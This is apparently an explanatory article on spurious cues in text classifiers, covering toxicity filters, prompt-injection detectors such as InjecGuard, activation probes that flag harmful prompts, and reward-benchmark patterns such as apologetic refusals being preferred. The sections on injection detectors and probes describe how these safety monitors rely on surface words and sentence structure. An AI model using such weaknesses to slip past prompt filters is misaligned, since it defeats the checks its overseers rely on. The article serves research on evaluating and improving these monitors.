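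### Identity terms in toxic comments

The word "gay" occurred in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the share was the same in the training set, roughly 58 percent of the comments with "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). By the same calculation, about 11 percent of the comments with "black" were toxic, hardly above average.

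Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the most skewed terms harmlessly. They added enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average at every text length, because short comments were more often toxic. They then filled templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" with about 50 identity terms, which gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. To measure how unevenly the filter treated the terms, they calculated

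sum over terms t of |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the filter flags, and FPRₜ is that rate for sentences containing term t. The sum of the gaps between FPRₜ and FPR fell from 74.1 to 52.9, so most of the unevenness remained. Overall performance hardly changed. A control model trained with the same number of random Wikipedia passages scored 77.7, so the choice of passages mattered. With about 50 terms, the sum for one model cannot exceed 50, so these totals probably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 points on average before the change and 11 after it.

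### Topic words from the way researchers collect posts

Abuse makes up a small share of posts on Twitter, so researchers often search for it with keywords. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets collected this way. Many of the tweets discuss whether women should be football commentators, often with sexist remarks. "Commentator" had the highest PMI for abuse, and "football", "announcer" and "sport" were also in the top ten. In a dataset closer to a random sample of tweets, the top ten were all abusive words.

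Wiegand and colleagues trained fastText on the keyword-based dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 percent of them as abusive, although at most 5 percent were. It therefore wrongly flagged at least two thirds of the harmless tweets.

On the dataset's own test data, the classifier had a macro F1 of 80.5 out of 100, which fell to 74.7 without 25 of the topic words. On five other datasets it scored between 53 and 62. Some of the drop across datasets may come from differences in the kinds of text and abuse, but classifiers trained on one of two more randomly sampled datasets and tested on the other scored about 85.

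One person wrote 99 percent of the racist tweets in the keyword-based dataset, and two people wrote over 70 percent of the sexist ones, so any word they favoured would become a cue.

### What a ranked list missed in CivilComments

To measure a filter's errors on real comments about different groups, researchers need labels for the groups each comment mentions. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced such labels for 450,000 online comments. The benchmark CivilComments-WILDS uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. It divides the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups.

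Ravuru and Srivastava found that an ordinary BERT model classified 92.6 percent of comments correctly overall but only 59.0 percent in its worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians. Its errors in that group were toxic comments it failed to flag, whereas Dixon and colleagues found non-toxic comments wrongly flagged as toxic.

They then looked for cues in the training data in two ways. The ten words with the highest PMI for the toxic class were all insults, and none were words for the eight identities. UNMASK, their automated search, did not use the identity labels, but its ten patterns included words for six of the eight, all except male and female.

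Insults fill the top-ten list because they can have a higher PMI with the toxic class than identity terms do. In Dixon and colleagues' data, "gay" has a PMI of ln 6, or 1.79, with that class, and "black" has 0.15. An insult that is toxic 95 percent of the time would have a PMI of about 2.29, and English has more than ten such insults.

A PMI ranking also puts the words most likely to cause false alarms near the bottom. A word can cause a false alarm only in a harmless comment, and words with a very high PMI occur in few of those. About 770 of the Wikipedia comments contained "black", and some 680 of those were harmless. If 95 percent of the comments containing an equally common insult were toxic, fewer than 40 would be harmless. References to one group are also spread over many words, such as "Muslim" and "Islam", which are ranked separately. An analyst worried about false alarms should therefore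 group related words and look well beyond the top of the list.

UNMASK's edits suggest that BERT relied on all ten patterns. Removing words for identity groups lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. But most edits could remove several patterns at once, so some of the drop may come from removing insults in the same comments. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a clear effect.

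Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, 67 points, even though they are part of what a toxicity filter measures. This casts doubt on Ravuru and Srivastava's view that sentiment words had no effect in film reviews because such words are part of the task.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the cues to retrain BERT's last layer on comments balanced by cue and label, keeping most of the model fixed.

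| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| PMI words that also passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Patterns from a language model, without those tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

UNMASK's result is slightly better than the 70.1 percent from an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. But using the filtered PMI words gave almost three quarters of UNMASK's gain. One likely reason is that the balanced data contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones, whatever the cue. Training on them makes the model call more comments toxic, which helps if its worst errors are toxic comments it misses. Retraining on data balanced only by label would show how much of the gain comes from this.

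The result also depended on the training method. With a product of experts, the worst-group score was 69.3 percent using the PMI words and 66.0 percent using UNMASK's patterns. Compared with the average of the three simpler versions, UNMASK's version was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones. A single worst-group score doesn't show this trade-off between false alarms and missed toxic comments.

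### False alarms from words typical of attacks

Prompt-safety classifiers screen the text that goes into a language model. Some are designed to detect prompt injection, instructions placed in a text to divert the model from its task. Words such as "ignore" and "cancel" are common in these attacks, but harmless prompts can contain them too, as when a programmer asks whether they can ignore a warning.

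Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. To find these words, they ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked them.

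The table gives the share of prompts that each system flagged. An ideal system would flag none in the first two columns and all in the third.

| System | NotInject | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| Deepset | 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
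| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |

Li and Liu attribute the false alarms to attack words. These words explain only part of the first three systems' false alarms, since those systems also flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless prompts. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case because it flagged three times as many prompts in NotInject as in the other set. The two sets may differ in other ways, so a better test would replace only the attack words in each prompt.

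To build their own classifier, InjecGuard, Li and Liu first trained a model and tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the model flagged might be a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with the flagged tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences added to the training data. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36 to 13 percent, and the share of attacks detected rose slightly.

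This check starts from the classifier's behaviour, so it can find words that a count would miss. But the same language model wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject, using the same instructions. The classifier may have learned to recognise that style as harmless, so harmless prompts written by people would be a fairer test.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives NotInject results for newer classifiers. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8 percent on prompts with one attack word to 10.6 percent on those with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5 percent. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms. Most of these systems look for harmful content in general, so their low rates don't show that dedicated injection detectors have improved. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers on datasets left out of training. In its tests, a Deepset detector flagged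 82.4 percent of harmless prompts, while one from ProtectAI flagged 4.2 percent but detected far fewer attacks.

### Probes and simple word counts

Another kind of prompt filter uses a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. Since the language model has processed the whole prompt, its activations might reflect what the prompt means rather than just which words it contains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security*, using probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

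The probes were at least 98 percent accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. But naive Bayes with counts of words or short word sequences scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95. On harmful prompts from datasets not used in training, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0 and 43 percent.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes flagged each version of prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

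| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 99% | 76% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 99.5% | 74% | 0.2% |

Sentence structure therefore seems to have been a strong cue. Attack-like words may also have been a cue, since the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process.

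Some of the harmless versions may have been nonsense, because GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The rephrased versions may also have resembled the harmless training prompts, many of which a language model had written. Still, the three language models were 96.5 to 100 percent accurate when Wang and colleagues asked them whether prompts were safe. The models could evidently distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes did not make good use of that ability.

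Wang and colleagues ran naive Bayes only on data like its training data. Similar scores there show that the test was easy, but the probes and naive Bayes may still have used different cues. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the two on data unlike the training data as well. It uses AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

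| Test set | Best text-only classifier | Probes on four models |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (also used for training) | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| OR-Bench (new) | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |

XSTest has alarming words in both its safe and unsafe prompts, so a classifier needs more than those words to separate them. The probes clearly had more information than the text-only classifier, but three of the four probes had a smaller lead over it on OR-Bench. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

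A filter with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because it applies one threshold to all prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) discusses this problem for harmful requests and legitimate work that involve the same material. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, while a harmful request about fraud scores 0.4 and a harmless one 0.2. The filter ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request.

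### Refusals, length and formatting in preference data

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model relies on a superficial cue, training can teach the chatbot to produce that cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's search and statistical tests on RewardBench2, a benchmark of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They did not test any reward model, so the results apply only to the benchmark.

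| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Linked to | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | prompt about personal information, answer with a refusal phrase | preferred | 161 |
| Safety | apologetic words, such as "sorry" | preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
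| Factuality | section headings | preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties (several valid answers) | answer much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |

Refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information, so the odds ratio of 161 is not in itself a concern. The cue is a problem only if a reward model also favours apologies when the request is harmless. A researcher could test for this by adding an apology to good answers to ordinary questions and checking whether their scores rise.

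Ravuru and Srivastava present the length patterns as a known bias of reward models. That bias usually favors long answers, but in these parts of RewardBench2 the longer answers tended to be the rejected ones, so a reward model with the usual bias would lose points. A model that simply gave apologies high scores, however, could do well on the safety questions.

Some patterns may come from only a few prompts. In the subset with several valid answers, naming a house from the Harry Potter books had an odds ratio of 3.6 for preferred answers. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the prompt would be a better unit for the test than the answer.

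### A bag-of-words baseline

Developers can check any of these systems against a bag-of-words classifier, which takes little compute to train. They train it on the same examples as the main classifier and compare the two on the same test data. If the baseline scores high, the test data can be sorted largely by vocabulary. When naive Bayes gets 97 percent right and a probe gets 99, for example, the test can provide little evidence that the probe relies on more than vocabulary.

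A large lead over a word-count baseline doesn't prove that the main classifier understands the text. For example, Wang and colleagues' probes responded to sentence structure, which word counts capture only partly. It helps to add baselines for text length and short word sequences, and to test whether editing the word-count baseline's most heavily weighted words in a text changes the main classifier's output.

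For a reward model, the baseline should use the two answers but not the prompt. The developer can subtract one answer's word counts from the other's and train a linear classifier on the differences to predict which answer people preferred. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, the preferred answers are recognisable without the prompt. That may be partly legitimate, since some answers are rude or incoherent whatever the prompt was.

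Developers should also test both the main classifier and the word-count classifier on a dataset from another source. For a filter, they can set the two thresholds so that both classifiers catch the same share of harmful texts, then compare how many harmless texts each one flags. If the main classifier flags as many as the word-count classifier, its extra complexity is not reducing false alarms.
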